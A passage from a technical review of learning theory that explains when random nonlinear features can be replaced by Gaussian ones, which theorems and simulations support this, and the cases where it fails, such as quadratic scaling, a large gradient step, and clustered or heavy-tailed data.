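The simplest theorems assume Gaussian features. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) states a typical one, which requires the eigenvalues η_i to stay bounded, the ratio of features to patterns to approach a constant, and the ridge to be positive.

The argument with the removed pattern needs less than this, mainly that xᵀAx stays close to its mean, Tr(CA), when the matrix A does not depend on x. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) explicitly assumes this, along with a finite sum of the η_i, and can then allow infinitely many features. The condition holds for independent ±1 features, at least when no single direction dominates A, but fails for features that share a random overall scale. For example, if half the patterns are bright images and half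 are dark, xᵀG₋x/P takes two different values, and a single g can't describe both.

For kernels, the condition can fail for the functions with small eigenvalues, so Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) treat these separately from the functions with large eigenvalues. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) sets out their assumptions, which include concentration for the functions with large eigenvalues and a further condition on the target. Atanasov and colleagues note that this approach gives explicit error bounds at finite P. They also list proofs for kernels on the sphere when P grows like a power of D.

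The theory can fail when inputs have few dimensions. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022) analyses a model in which, without a ridge, the test error depends on the positions of just two patterns. This error is not self-averaging, so the replica prediction fails. The prediction becomes accurate once the ridge exceeds a size that depends on the number of patterns.

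When the features are nonlinear functions of random weights, the resolvent contains several correlated random matrices. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023) prove a formula for this case in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*. The formula requires that the matrices stay bounded, that the equation for the resolvent is stable under small changes, and that all the randomness comes from Gaussian variables. Stability has no simple general test, so they have to verify it for each problem.

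### Why the route stops at squared loss

The resolvent describes ridge regression because the best weights are G times a vector that is linear in the labels. Yaakoubi and colleagues use this formula to check the quadratic case of their more general theory. The labels need not be linear in the features. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) applies squared loss to labels of ±1 and finds the same kind of equation for the effective ridge.

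For a teacher perceptron with Gaussian inputs, the best linear prediction of the label is √(2/π) times the teacher's field. The remaining variance, 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, acts as noise. Without a ridge, the sign of the student's output misclassifies 34% of new patterns at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1 and 21% at α = 2. Ridgeless regression is therefore no better than guessing at α = 1, where even Hebb's rule does much better.

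With other losses, such as the logistic loss, the best weights solve a nonlinear equation and have no closed formula. Small changes in the weights still involve a resolvent, but each pattern's contribution to its covariance matrix is multiplied by the curvature of the loss at that pattern's field. These curvatures depend on the trained weights, and hence on all the patterns, so the spectrum of Ĉ no longer determines the error. One must find the distribution of the trained fields at the same time, as the replica method does for the perceptron.

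## When can nonlinear features be replaced by Gaussian ones?

If a large network's hidden layer is random and stays fixed, we can often replace its outputs with Gaussian variables of the same mean and covariance without changing the training and test errors. This works even though the outputs are neither Gaussian nor independent. They are not Gaussian because, for example, a ReLU neuron, which outputs max(u, 0) when its summed input is u, gives exactly zero for half of all inputs. They are not independent because all the neurons respond to the same input. With this Gaussian equivalence, the replica method applies to nonlinear features for any convex loss, including losses that the random-matrix formulas for regression cannot handle.

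### The random-features model

An input g has D independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1. A fixed random matrix F has N columns f₁, …, f_N, whose entries are Gaussian with variance 1/D, so each column has length close to 1. Hidden neuron i computes f_i·g and applies a nonlinear function σ. Its output is feature i:

x_i = σ(f_i·g), or x = σ(Fᵀg) for all N features together.

Training adjusts only the output weights w, and the student's field is h = w·x/√N. The teacher acts on the input itself, so the label y is a function of ξ·g, where ξ is a fixed unit vector. D, N and P go to infinity with fixed ratios.

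Random features were introduced to approximate kernel regression with less computation, and they reproduce it when N is much larger than P and D. In *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) also interpret the same equations with x as the observed data, for example an image with N pixels, and g as the D underlying quantities that determine the image and its label.

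Gaussian equivalence replaces the features by

σ(Fᵀg) → μ₀ + μ₁Fᵀg + μ₂z,

where z is a vector of N independent standard Gaussian variables, drawn afresh for every pattern. With u a standard Gaussian variable, the three constants are

μ₀ = E[σ(u)], μ₁ = E[uσ(u)], μ₂² = E[σ(u)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

The straight line that best fits σ under the Gaussian distribution is μ₀ + μ₁u, and μ₂ is the typical size of the remainder.

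| σ(u) | μ₀ | μ₁ | μ₂ | Share of variance in the linear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.301 | 73% |
| tanh(u) | 0 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 93% |
| erf(u) | 0 | 0.651 | 0.200 | 91% |
| sign(u) | 0 | 0.798 | 0.603 | 64% |

### Why the nonlinear part behaves like noise

The Hermite polynomials are He₀ = 1, He₁ = u, He₂ = u² − 1, He₃ = u³ − 3u and so on. They are uncorrelated with one another when u is a standard Gaussian variable, and any σ with finite variance is a sum of them:

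σ(u) = Σ c_k He_k(u)/√k!.

Here c₀ = μ₀, c₁ = μ₁, and the squares of all the later coefficients add up to μ₂². If two standard Gaussian variables have correlation ρ, the covariance of their k-th Hermite polynomials is k!ρᵏ, and polynomials of different order stay uncorrelated. For columns of length 1, the covariance of features i and j is therefore

μ₁²ρ + c₂²ρ² + c₃²ρ³ + …, with ρ = f_i·f_j.

For a feature with itself, ρ = 1 and the terms add up to μ₁² + μ₂². For two different features, ρ is about 1/√D in size. At D = 200 this is about 0.07, so for ReLU the linear term is about 0.018 and the quadratic term about 0.0004. The covariance matrix is therefore close to μ₁²FᵀF plus μ₂² times the identity matrix, which is the covariance matrix of the replacement.

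Small entries can still add up, since the matrix has N² of them. The cubic terms can be neglected, because together they contribute eigenvalues of at most about N/D^(3/2), which tends to zero. The quadratic terms are all positive and produce one eigenvalue of about c₂²N/D, in a single direction out of N, the one where all weights are equal. This eigenvalue comes from the length of g, since an unusually long input raises u² − 1 for most neurons at once. If σ is odd (σ(−u) = −σ(u)), then c₂ = 0 and the eigenvalue does not appear.

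Even when the covariances match, the remainder is a fixed function of g rather than random noise, so a student with enough features could exploit it. But quadratic functions alone form a space of about D²/2 dimensions. When N is proportional to D, the features span a vanishing fraction of that space, so the student can't combine them into a useful quadratic function.

In this limit the student's field is a linear function of the input plus noise. Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* that the trained output therefore effectively does not depend on the input if μ₁ = 0, and can only represent functions with zero mean if μ₀ = 0.

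The noise limits the student even when the teacher is linear and the number of patterns is unlimited. The share of the variance of ξ·g that no linear function of the features can predict is

v = (1/D) Tr[1 + (μ₁²/μ₂²)FFᵀ]⁻¹.

For erf features, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives v ≈ 26% at N = D and 1.0% at N = 10D. If the labels are the signs of the teacher's field, the test error is then arccos(√(1 − v))/π, or about 17% and 3.25%. The second value agrees with the full replica calculation of Gerace and colleagues, in which the error at N = 10D levels off at 3.25% as the number of patterns grows. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) treats the unpredictable part as additional label noise when calculating how reliable a classifier's confidence is.

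### The replica calculation

The calculation of Gerace and colleagues follows the same recipe as for the perceptron. Take n students with weights w¹, …, wⁿ and a σ with μ₀ = 0. By Gaussian equivalence, their fields and the teacher's field ξ·g are jointly Gaussian, with covariances

E[h_a h_b] = μ₁²p_ab + μ₂²q_ab and E[h_a(ξ·g)] = μ₁R_a.

The order parameters are

q_ab = (1/N) wᵃ·wᵇ, p_ab = (1/N) (Fwᵃ)·(Fwᵇ), R_a = ξ·Fwᵃ/√N.

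The first is the usual overlap of two weight vectors. The vector Fw determines the linear function of g that a student computes. So p compares these functions between two students, and R compares a student's function with the teacher's. A similar mixture of two overlaps describes the Hopfield network whose patterns are built from features.

A Hubbard-Stratonovich field then separates the replicas in the pattern term, as it does for the perceptron. The weights need a different treatment because F mixes all the entries of w, so their integral does not split into N equal factors. With a ridge penalty it is still a Gaussian integral, and its value depends on F only through the eigenvalues of FFᵀ. The calculation thus combines the perceptron's pattern term with a weight term from random matrix theory. Replica symmetry is safe for a convex loss with a ridge, since there is only one minimum. For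 a teacher and student that both output signs, the test error is

arccos(μ₁R/√(μ₁²p + μ₂²q))/π,

where p and q are now the overlaps of the trained weight vector with itself.

This result explains where the peak of double descent lies for classification. With squared loss and a very small ridge, the test error peaks at N = P. With logistic loss, Gerace and colleagues find that it peaks where the training patterns become linearly separable. If P is much smaller than D, the features are nearly independent and the peak is at α = 2, Cover's value. As P/D increases, the features become more correlated and the patterns easier to separate, so the peak moves to larger α.

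The formula also gives the same prediction for all matrices F with the same eigenvalues, whether random or deterministic. Gerace and colleagues tested this at D = 256 with two deterministic matrices from signal processing, the Hadamard and cosine transforms. Their simulations agreed with the prediction for random orthogonal matrices, which gave lower errors than Gaussian matrices.

Sebastian Goldt and coworkers had earlier proved that the fields are Gaussian for fixed weights that satisfy certain "balance conditions". These require sums such as √(D/N) Σᵢ wᵢF_ki to stay bounded as N grows, which excludes weight vectors too closely aligned with any one row of F. The replica integral runs over all weight vectors, including those that violate the conditions. Gerace and colleagues assumed without proof that vectors drawn from the Gibbs distribution satisfy the conditions, and relied on simulations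 to support this.

### What Hu and Lu proved

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved the equivalence for trained weights without using replicas. They assume the following:

- D, N and P go to infinity with fixed ratios, and the inputs g are Gaussian.
- The loss is convex in the student's field and has a suitably bounded third derivative. Squared and logistic loss qualify.
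- The penalty on the weights is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. A ridge with λ > 0 qualifies.
- σ is odd and its first three derivatives are bounded. This includes tanh and erf but excludes ReLU and sign.
- The columns of F are independent Gaussian vectors, drawn independently of the inputs.

Let e_A be the minimum training cost per weight, including the penalty, for the nonlinear features, and let e_B be the same quantity for their Gaussian replacement. For any number c and any ε between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

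Prob(|e_A − c| ≥ 2ε) ≤ Prob(|e_B − c| ≥ ε) + (ln N)ᵏ/(ε√N)

once N ≥ 1/ε², where k is some fixed power and a constant factor is left out. The same inequality holds with A and B exchanged. If one of the two costs approaches a definite value as N grows, the other must approach the same value.

The test error depends on two properties of the trained weights that the minimum cost alone does not determine: the variance of the student's field on new patterns and its covariance with the teacher's field. Hu and Lu add a small multiple of each quantity to the cost and differentiate the minimum with respect to the multiplier. Physicists do the same when they add J·O(w) to the exponent of a partition function to find the average of O. The theorem also covers these modified costs, so the derivatives agree for nonlinear and Gaussian features, provided that the limiting cost exists and is differentiable.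 The two test errors therefore converge to the same value, but the proof gives no rate of convergence.

### Swapping one pattern at a time

The proof starts with a training set of nonlinear patterns and replaces them one by one with Gaussian patterns that keep the same inputs and labels. Jarl Lindeberg introduced this swapping method in 1922 to prove the central limit theorem. If each of the P = αN swaps changes the average cost per weight by only about 1/N^(3/2), the total change is of order 1/√N.

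To examine one swap, Hu and Lu leave the pattern out and train on all the others. The resulting weights are independent of the missing pattern. Let h₀ be the field they produce on it. Putting the pattern back raises the minimum total cost by approximately

min over h of [ℓ(h) + (h − h₀)²/(2γ)].

ℓ is the loss on this pattern, and the second term is the price of moving the weights away from their previous optimum. The number γ equals xᵀH⁻¹x/N, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost without the pattern. It is nearly the same for the nonlinear pattern and its Gaussian replacement, because both have almost the same covariance. The swap therefore matters only if h₀ has a different distribution in the two cases.

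Because the weights no longer depend on the pattern, a central limit theorem can settle this. The ordinary version does not apply, since the features are dependent. Hu and Lu use a method due to Charles Stein, which rests on the fact that a variable h with mean 0 and variance 1 is Gaussian exactly when

E[hψ(h)] = E[ψ′(h)]

for every smooth, bounded function ψ with bounded slope. How far a variable violates this equation measures how far it is from Gaussian.

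To bound the violation, they take one feature i and subtract the part correlated with f_i·g from the summed input of every other neuron j. The remainder is independent of feature i, because uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent. Since σ is odd, feature i has mean zero, so its product with any function of the altered features averages to zero. The subtraction changes each input by only about 1/√D, so a Taylor expansion can account for the difference. The final error is at most the largest weight divided by √N, times a power of ln N.

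The remaining step is to show that training does not produce a dominant weight. Hu and Lu prove that, with probability close to 1, the largest trained weight is at most a power of ln N. They need F to be random only for this step. The rest of the argument works for any fixed F of bounded norm whose columns are nearly orthogonal and have length close to 1.

The same proof gives a weaker bound when the output is discontinuous, as in classification. For given weights, the error in the central limit theorem then shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors. N^(−1/8) is still 0.32 at N = 10,000, and the constants are unknown, so the theorem does not show how large a network must be for the equivalence to be accurate.

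### Evidence from simulations

The simulations suggest that a few hundred features are enough for the Gaussian replacement to be accurate. Hu and Lu used 200 inputs and 600 patterns, varied the number of features N, and averaged over 100 trials. In one experiment, a student with ReLU features learned a linear teacher with squared loss. In the other, a student with tanh features learned to classify with logistic loss. In both experiments, the training and test errors were very close to those with Gaussian features, and both sets of errors matched the theoretical curves for an infinite network.

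The theorem does not cover the ReLU result, because ReLU is not odd and has a kink. It also does not cover a similar test by Gerace and colleagues, who used sign features and logistic loss, also with 200 inputs and 600 patterns. The oddness and smoothness assumptions therefore seem to be needed more for the proof than for the equivalence itself.

As in other models, the fields of the training patterns need not be Gaussian. In a third simulation by Hu and Lu, with logistic loss, 600 inputs, 900 tanh features and 1,800 patterns, these fields became less Gaussian as the ridge penalty decreased.

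### Weaker assumptions and other features

Hu and Lu outline how to remove some of their assumptions. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yh), which has a kink, one can prove the result for a smoothed version and let the smoothing shrink as N grows, though this gives a slower rate. For a σ that is not odd, one can subtract the mean μ₀ from every feature and treat the sum of the weights as a separate variable. That argument also requires the equivalence to hold for all values of the sum at once, which they left unproved.

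Strong convexity was harder to remove, because Hu and Lu's proof follows the best weights through every swap, and without strong convexity a single pattern could move those weights a long way. The gradual interpolation of Saeed and Montanari avoids this problem by bounding the change in the minimum cost without following the weights that achieve it. Their theorem allows nonconvex losses and students with several outputs, as long as the best weights give Gaussian fields on new patterns. It covers random features and neural tangent features, which are the derivatives of a two-layer network's output with respect to its first-layer weights. Neural tangent features describe a network whose weights barely move during training. Their result for the test error requires additional conditions.

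Saeed and Montanari mention later work that extends this proof to maximum-margin classifiers and to regression with missing entries, and uses it to approximately solve the problem of fitting an ellipsoid through random points.

There is less evidence for features that a network has learned. In 2022 Clarté and colleagues listed proofs for random features, neural tangent features and features of data drawn from mixtures, but described the equivalence for trained networks as a conjecture. It is plausible when the trained layers are fixed and the output weights are fitted to fresh data, because those layers are then independent of the new patterns. But the columns of their weight matrices need not be nearly orthogonal, so the argument for treating the nonlinear part as independent noise no longer applies. One would have to measure the covariance of the features instead of calculating it from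 three constants.

For real images, the support is indirect and limited to squared loss. The learning curves that Canatar and colleagues predicted for MNIST and CIFAR-10 show that means and covariances can be enough to predict the error of regression on images. The curves do not test the specific replacement by μ₀, μ₁ and μ₂, which assumes Gaussian inputs.

### Training on derivatives

Training data sometimes include the target function's derivatives as well as its values. Physicists who model the forces between atoms, for example, can compute both an energy and its derivatives. Fisher and colleagues analysed this case for random features. Their loss adds the squared error on the function's value to a weighted squared error on its derivatives along k random directions, where k stays fixed as the network grows.

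The derivative of the student's output contains σ′, so they need a second replacement:

σ′(Fᵀg) → μ₀′ + μ₁′Fᵀg + μ₂′z′.

The constants are defined as before, with σ′ in place of σ. Integration by parts shows that μ₀′ equals μ₁. For ReLU, whose derivative is a step from 0 to 1, the constants are 0.5, 0.399 and 0.301, which are the earlier values with the first two swapped. Fisher and colleagues support this joint replacement partly with numerical tests and then use the replica method, so their result is not a theorem.

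The test error in this problem is not self-averaging, because it depends on how well the k directions line up with the teacher's vector, and this alignment stays random however large D becomes. Fisher and colleagues therefore hold the alignment fixed during the replica calculation and average over it at the end, which gives a full probability distribution for the error. The predicted mean and quartiles agreed well with 1,000 simulations that used D = 100, ReLU features, one direction and 2.345 patterns per input dimension.

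Derivatives helped mainly when the network had few features relative to the amount of data. They also shift the peak of the test error, since each pattern supplies k + 1 equations for the weights instead of one. In the example with ReLU features, adding derivatives to the training of a very wide network improved its predictions of the derivatives only slightly and made its predictions of the function worse, even though the data contained no noise. Gaussian equivalence suggests that this is partly because the student can represent only a linear function of the input and a linear approximation to its slope, so the rest of the derivative data acts as noise.

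## When does the Gaussian replacement give wrong predictions?

Gaussian equivalence treats the nonlinear part of the features as noise, which works when N is proportional to the input dimension D. When N and P both grow like D², a student can learn quadratic functions of the input, and whether the Gaussian replacement still gives correct predictions depends on the target.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, start with a student whose features are all the quadratic functions of a Gaussian input g, namely the products g_i g_j and the functions (g_i² − 1)/√2. At D = 50 there are 1,275 of them. A symmetric matrix B holds the weights, and the student's output is

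h = (gᵀBg − Tr B)/√2 = Σ b_k (u_k² − 1)/√2,

where the b_k are the eigenvalues of B and the u_k are independent standard Gaussian variables. The output is therefore a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables (squares of Gaussians), shifted to mean zero. As with the local field of a perceptron, it is close to Gaussian only if no term dominates. For an output of variance 1, the fourth cumulant is 12 Σ b_k⁴. This is about 24/D for a random matrix, or 0.5 at D = 50. If B has a single non-zero eigenvalue, it is 12 at every D.

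For a noiseless quadratic target with matrix B\*, ridge regression finds B = aB\* plus a remainder whose eigenvalues all tend to zero. The remainder adds independent Gaussian noise c·z to the output. Wen and colleagues compare two kinds of target:

- **Spread over many directions.** No eigenvalue of B\* dominates, so the target t is nearly Gaussian. The student's output is at + cz, and the Gaussian model describes the pair correctly.
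- **Along one direction ξ.** With u = ξ·g, the target is t = (u² − 1)/√2 and the output is a(u² − 1)/√2 + cz. The means and covariances are the same as before, but a chi-squared term remains however large D becomes.

Suppose we use the sign of h to predict the sign of t. If a = c, the Gaussian formula arccos(R)/π gives an error of 25%, but the true error is about 29% when the target lies along one direction. When the student is very accurate (c much smaller than a), the true error is 14% lower than the Gaussian prediction.

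### Four combinations of losses

Wen and colleagues then tested ReLU random features with D = 50, P = 1,250 and a ridge of 0.001. They used two targets. The first was the cubic polynomial 1 + √2(u² − 1) + (u³ − 3u)/√6, where u is a single projection of the input. The second had quadratic and cubic parts of the same variance, but with random coefficients over all the quadratic and cubic functions of the input. The Gaussian model gives the same predictions for both targets because it depends only on means and covariances. The table shows where these predictions matched the simulations. The 0–1 loss counts misclassified patterns.

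| Training loss | Test loss | Spread-out target | One-direction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared | squared | correct | correct |
| squared | 0–1 | correct | wrong |
| hinge | squared | correct | wrong |
| hinge | 0–1 | correct | wrong |

For given weights, the mean squared test error is

E[y²] − 2w·E[yx]/√N + wᵀE[xxᵀ]w/N,

which contains nothing beyond second moments. The 0–1 loss depends on the whole joint distribution of label and output.

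The training loss matters because it determines the weights. In Hu and Lu's proof, a pattern's effect on the minimum cost depends on h₀, its field before it is added to the training set. For half the squared error, adding the pattern raises the cost by (y − h₀)²/(2(1 + γ)), where γ is as in their proof, and the average increase again depends only on second moments. For the hinge loss, the increase is not quadratic in h₀, so the shape of the distribution of h₀ affects the trained weights, and the Gaussian replacement then gives the wrong value even for the squared test error.

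Theorists use the term "Gaussian equivalence" for several different claims. Yaakoubi and colleagues distinguish performance universality, which means that the errors are equal, from score universality, which means that the student's output is Gaussian. For ridge regression with a linear teacher, they derive performance universality without needing score universality.

Other results concern only the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix. *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features* (Kanazawa, 2026) proves such a result for complex-valued networks. The replacement needs two linear terms, one in the neuron's summed input and one in that input's complex conjugate. For example, if a neuron outputs the real part of its input, a replacement without the conjugate term would treat half of the output's variance as independent noise.

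### Keeping the non-Gaussian directions

Wen and colleagues repair the theory by treating the few directions that determine the label separately. If the label depends on u = ξ·g, their conditional Gaussian model replaces feature i by

μ₀ + μ₁(f_i·ξ)u + c₂(f_i·ξ)²(u² − 1)/√2 + Gaussian part,

where c₂ is the second Hermite coefficient of the nonlinearity. The Gaussian part is independent of u and reproduces the covariance of everything else. If the label depends on s directions, the model retains s linear and s(s + 1)/2 quadratic functions of them, so three directions require nine functions.

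The proportional limit does not need this correction because the quadratic term is too small there. The numbers (f_i·ξ)² form a vector of length about √(3N)/D, which limits how much of u² − 1 a student with weights of length √N can extract. This length is 0.017 for N = D = 10,000 and tends to zero as N and D grow in proportion, but it stays at √3 when N = D².

The conditional model reduces to the ordinary Gaussian one if the label depends only on spread-out polynomials of degree two or higher. Wen and colleagues use the fourth moment theorem of David Nualart and Giovanni Peccati to decide whether a polynomial is spread out. According to the theorem, a variance-1 sum of Hermite polynomials of one fixed degree becomes Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment tends to 3, the Gaussian value. Multiplying a spread-out polynomial by even one projection ξ·g can make the Gaussian model's predictions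 wrong.

The Gaussian replacement also gives wrong predictions when it is applied to the wrong variable. For example, if the label depends on u² − 1 in the proportional limit, the predictions are correct when u is treated as Gaussian, but not when u² − 1 is.

Wen and colleagues prove that the random features and the conditional model give the same limiting training error when N and P are proportional to D². Their proof swaps the patterns in two rounds. The first replaces all Hermite components of degree three and higher with Gaussian ones, and the second does the same for the quadratic components outside the label's directions. The second round requires that the trained weights do not concentrate on any of those other directions, meaning that no eigenvalue of Σ w_i f_i f_iᵀ/√N stays large once the label's directions are removed.

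The theorem assumes a smooth convex loss, a ridge penalty that shrinks at most logarithmically, and a polynomial nonlinearity whose linear coefficient μ₁ decreases slowly with D. The test error result also requires a smooth test loss, some curvature in the training loss, and a condition on how the minimum cost responds to small changes. ReLU features, the hinge loss and the 0–1 loss fall outside these assumptions, so the evidence for the test grid is numerical.

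The conditional model also predicts when a student can classify its whole training set correctly. Wen and colleagues tested this in simulations with D = 50 and P = 1,125, each repeated 60 times, varying the number of features and how strongly the labels depended on u. The observed boundary between settings where the student could and could not do so closely followed the conditional prediction, but not the Gaussian one. For completely random labels, the boundary lies at N = P/2, Cover's value α = 2. In another test, two parallel planes, u = 1 and u = −1, separated the true classes, and the conditional model accurately predicted how the student's answers changed across them.

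### Other powers of the input dimension

In *Random features and polynomial rules*, Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2024) let P and N grow as different powers of D. Their teacher is a polynomial with random coefficients, so it is of the spread-out kind. They assume without proof that the teacher's and student's outputs on a new input are jointly Gaussian, and check the results by simulation.

The calculation again expands the feature covariances in powers of ρ, the overlap of two neurons' weight vectors. The matrix with entries ρᵏ represents polynomials of degree k, of which there are about Dᵏ/k!. If N grows like D^L, the features can resolve these polynomials only up to degree L, and the higher terms act as independent noise. The network is thus equivalent to a noisy polynomial of degree L, with separate overlaps for each degree. There are three regimes:

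- **P much smaller than N.** The network behaves like kernel regression with infinitely many features and learns the teacher one degree at a time, as kernels on the sphere do.
- **P much larger than N.** The student becomes the best polynomial of degree L. The error vanishes if the teacher's degree is at most L. Otherwise the student is left with the error of the best degree-L approximation.
- **P comparable to N.** The test error has the usual peak, whose height depends on the ridge.

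Aguirre-López and colleagues tested a student with D = 30 inputs and N = 10,000 features, trained with squared loss on the signs of a teacher's output. The teacher's linear and quadratic parts had equal variance. The student's error fell in two steps, near P = D and P = D²/2, then peaked near P = N. For large D, the error between the two steps should plateau at 25%, because a student that has learned only the linear part has an overlap of 1/√2 with the teacher. The theory matched averages over 50 simulations across several orders of magnitude in P. When they instead fixed P at 10,000 and varied N, polynomials of degree one, two and three each described the results in the range of N predicted by the scaling argument.

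These successes do not extend to targets that depend on only a few directions when the loss is not quadratic. Wen and colleagues expect that when N and P are proportional to D³ or a higher power of D, the conditional model must also retain higher-degree functions of the directions that the label depends on. In December 2025 they listed two companion papers as in preparation, one on this extension and one with the explicit error formulas.

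### A large gradient step

Training the first layer can create the same problem with far fewer patterns. Take the label y = u + (u² − 1)/√2, whose linear and quadratic parts have equal variance, and let P and N be proportional to D. Under Gaussian equivalence, a student with random features can learn only the linear part, so at least half of the label's variance stays unexplained.

Now take one gradient step on the first-layer weights f_i with squared loss, starting from small output weights. To leading order, f_i changes by an amount proportional to

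w_i μ₁v, with v = (1/P) Σ yg,

where the sum runs over the patterns. Every neuron moves along the same direction v, by an amount that depends on its output weight w_i. The average of yg is ξ, and the finite sample adds noise of length about √(2D/P). With 10 patterns per input dimension, v has an overlap of about 0.91 with ξ.

Let s be a neuron's typical overlap with the direction of v. The vector multiplying the quadratic function of v·g has length about √N·s². Before the step, s is about 1/√D, so this length is negligible. It becomes of order 1 when the step raises s to about N^(−1/4). For N = D = 10,000, this is an increase from 0.01 to 0.1. After a smaller step, the Gaussian replacement still gives correct predictions. After a larger one, a student that refits its output weights on fresh patterns can use a nonlinear function of v·g. At an overlap of 0.91, a quadratic function of v·g alone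 explains about 69% of the quadratic part of the label, none of which can be learned under the Gaussian model.

One can again treat the features as Gaussian once v·g is fixed, but both their mean and their covariance depend on the value of v·g. Yaakoubi and colleagues give the output distribution for any model of this kind, which is a mixture of Gaussians. Variation in either the mean or the variance can make it non-Gaussian.

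### Clustered and heavy-tailed data

So far the inputs themselves have been Gaussian. In real data, a few hidden variables, such as the type of object in a photograph, can influence all the features at once. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) studies a minimal example. A label of ±1 sits at the root of a binary tree. Each child copies its parent's value, but with probability ε the sign is flipped. The N values at the bottom are the features, from which a perceptron has to recover the label.

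A majority vote over the features is not Gaussian, even though its weights are equal, because the features share ancestors. For ε = 2% and a very deep tree, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance predicts an error of 0.05%, but the true error is at least 2%. With probability about 2ε, exactly one of the root's two children has the wrong value. The two halves of the tree then favor opposite labels and the vote is wrong half the time, which contributes about ε to the error. For small ε, the Gaussian prediction is exponentially small, roughly e^(−1/(8ε)). The two distributions approach each other only near ε ≈ 0.146, where the vote stops carrying information about the label in a very deep tree.

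Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore keep the exact distribution of the vote and treat only the directions at right angles to it as Gaussian. The replica calculation then accurately describes the measured learning curves, provided it also accounts for the tree's finite depth. With a weak ridge and for a range of ε, the error first drops when P is of order N^ω, with ω below 1, and peaks when P is of order N. A theory restricted to P proportional to N would miss the first drop.

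The Gaussian replacement can also fail when the data form ordinary clusters. Wen and colleagues summarise earlier work which found that replacing a mixture of Gaussians with a single Gaussian of the same covariance fails if the teacher's weights are correlated with the data or if the clusters have different covariances. They also report that the replacement is valid when the labels are random.

Yaakoubi and colleagues found that a classifier's outputs on the handwritten digits of MNIST were not Gaussian, and that the Gaussian theory predicted its performance poorly. Their own theory, which keeps the non-Gaussian part of the output, fitted much better, but it relies on an unproved extension of Gordon's inequality to non-Gaussian data. This failure is compatible with the accurate learning curves that Canatar and colleagues obtained for the same images, because they trained with squared loss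 and measured squared error.

Squared loss does not protect against every kind of data, however. Multiply each Gaussian pattern by a random scale whose square is 0.1 for half the patterns and 1.9 for the other half. The features remain uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. For ridgeless regression at α = 2, the Gaussian formula σ²/(α − 1) gives an excess error of σ², where σ² is the noise in the labels. With random scales the error is σ²χ instead, and removing one pattern, as in the resolvent argument, shows that χ solves

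average of scale²·χ/(1 + scale²·χ) = 1/α.

The solution is χ = 1/√(0.1 × 1.9) ≈ 2.3, so the true error is more than twice the prediction. Patterns with small scales contain little information about the weights but just as much label noise as the others.

A heavy-tailed distribution of scales makes this worse. If the variance is infinite, the Gaussian model has no covariance matrix to match. Kanazawa notes that nonlinear features of heavy-tailed matrices also behave differently, citing 2026 work by Guionnet and Piccolo.

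### Signal in higher-order correlations

Two classes can have the same mean and covariance and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each input has 100 independent entries, which are ±1 in one class and standard Gaussian in the other. A Gaussian replacement makes the classes identical and predicts an error of 50%. But the sum of the fourth powers of the entries is always 100 in the first class and typically between 200 and 400 in the second. A student with these powers as features would therefore make almost no errors.

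Random features may not reveal the difference between the two classes. A neuron with random first-layer weights receives a weighted sum of all the entries, and for ±1 inputs the fourth cumulant of this sum is only about −6/D. The network's features therefore look almost the same in both classes, so a prediction that the student does little better than guessing can be right for this student but wrong for another.

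The same distinction applies when the label is the sign of a product u₁u₂ of two projections. No linear function of the input is correlated with this label. In the proportional limit, the Gaussian model correctly predicts that a random-features student can do no better than chance. When N and P are of order D², the student can learn the product, which the conditional model keeps explicitly. In *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, Cranston, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask more generally whether linear replacements remain meaningful when no plane can separate the classes, and study quadratic replacements for the features of a one-layer network.

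| Condition | Gaussian replacement |
|---|---|
| N and P of order D², target spread over many directions | Correct, with a proof for smooth losses and polynomial nonlinearities |
| N and P of order D², target along a few directions, squared loss throughout | Correct |
| The same target with any other training or test loss | Wrong; keep the label's directions explicitly |
| Other powers of D, random polynomial target | Accurate in simulations |
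| First layer after a large gradient step | Wrong; condition on the direction of the step |
| A few hidden variables influence all features | Can be badly wrong for classification |
| Random overall scale or heavy tails | Can be wrong even for squared loss |
| Classes that differ only in higher moments | Predicts guessing; wrong if the features detect those moments |

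## Do the methods work when the hidden layers are trained?

With fixed random features, training changes only the output weights. If training also adjusts the first layer, the features depend on the data, and the output contains products of weights from different layers. The loss is no longer convex, and no simple formula gives the best weights. The central limit theorem and the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation still work in certain limits, but how much feature learning they describe depends on how fast P grows with the size of the network.

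Take a network with D inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons. For an input g, its output is

h(g) = (1/√N) Σᵢ wᵢ σ(fᵢ·g).

Before training, all weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The output weights wᵢ have variance v, and the entries of fᵢ have variance 1/D. The loss is half the squared error. The student is a random draw from the Gibbs distribution, which is the Bayesian posterior for label noise of variance 1/β.

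### The infinitely wide network

For P fixed inputs, the outputs of an untrained network are sums over N independent neurons. As N goes to infinity, the central limit theorem makes these P outputs jointly Gaussian with covariance

K_μν = v·E[σ(f·g^μ) σ(f·g^ν)],

where the average runs over the first-layer weights f of a single neuron. Statisticians call a random function with this property a Gaussian process, and K is its kernel. Training conditions the Gaussian variables on the labels. Let k be the vector of kernel values between a new input and the patterns, and k₀ the new input's kernel value with itself. The trained network's output on the new input is Gaussian, with

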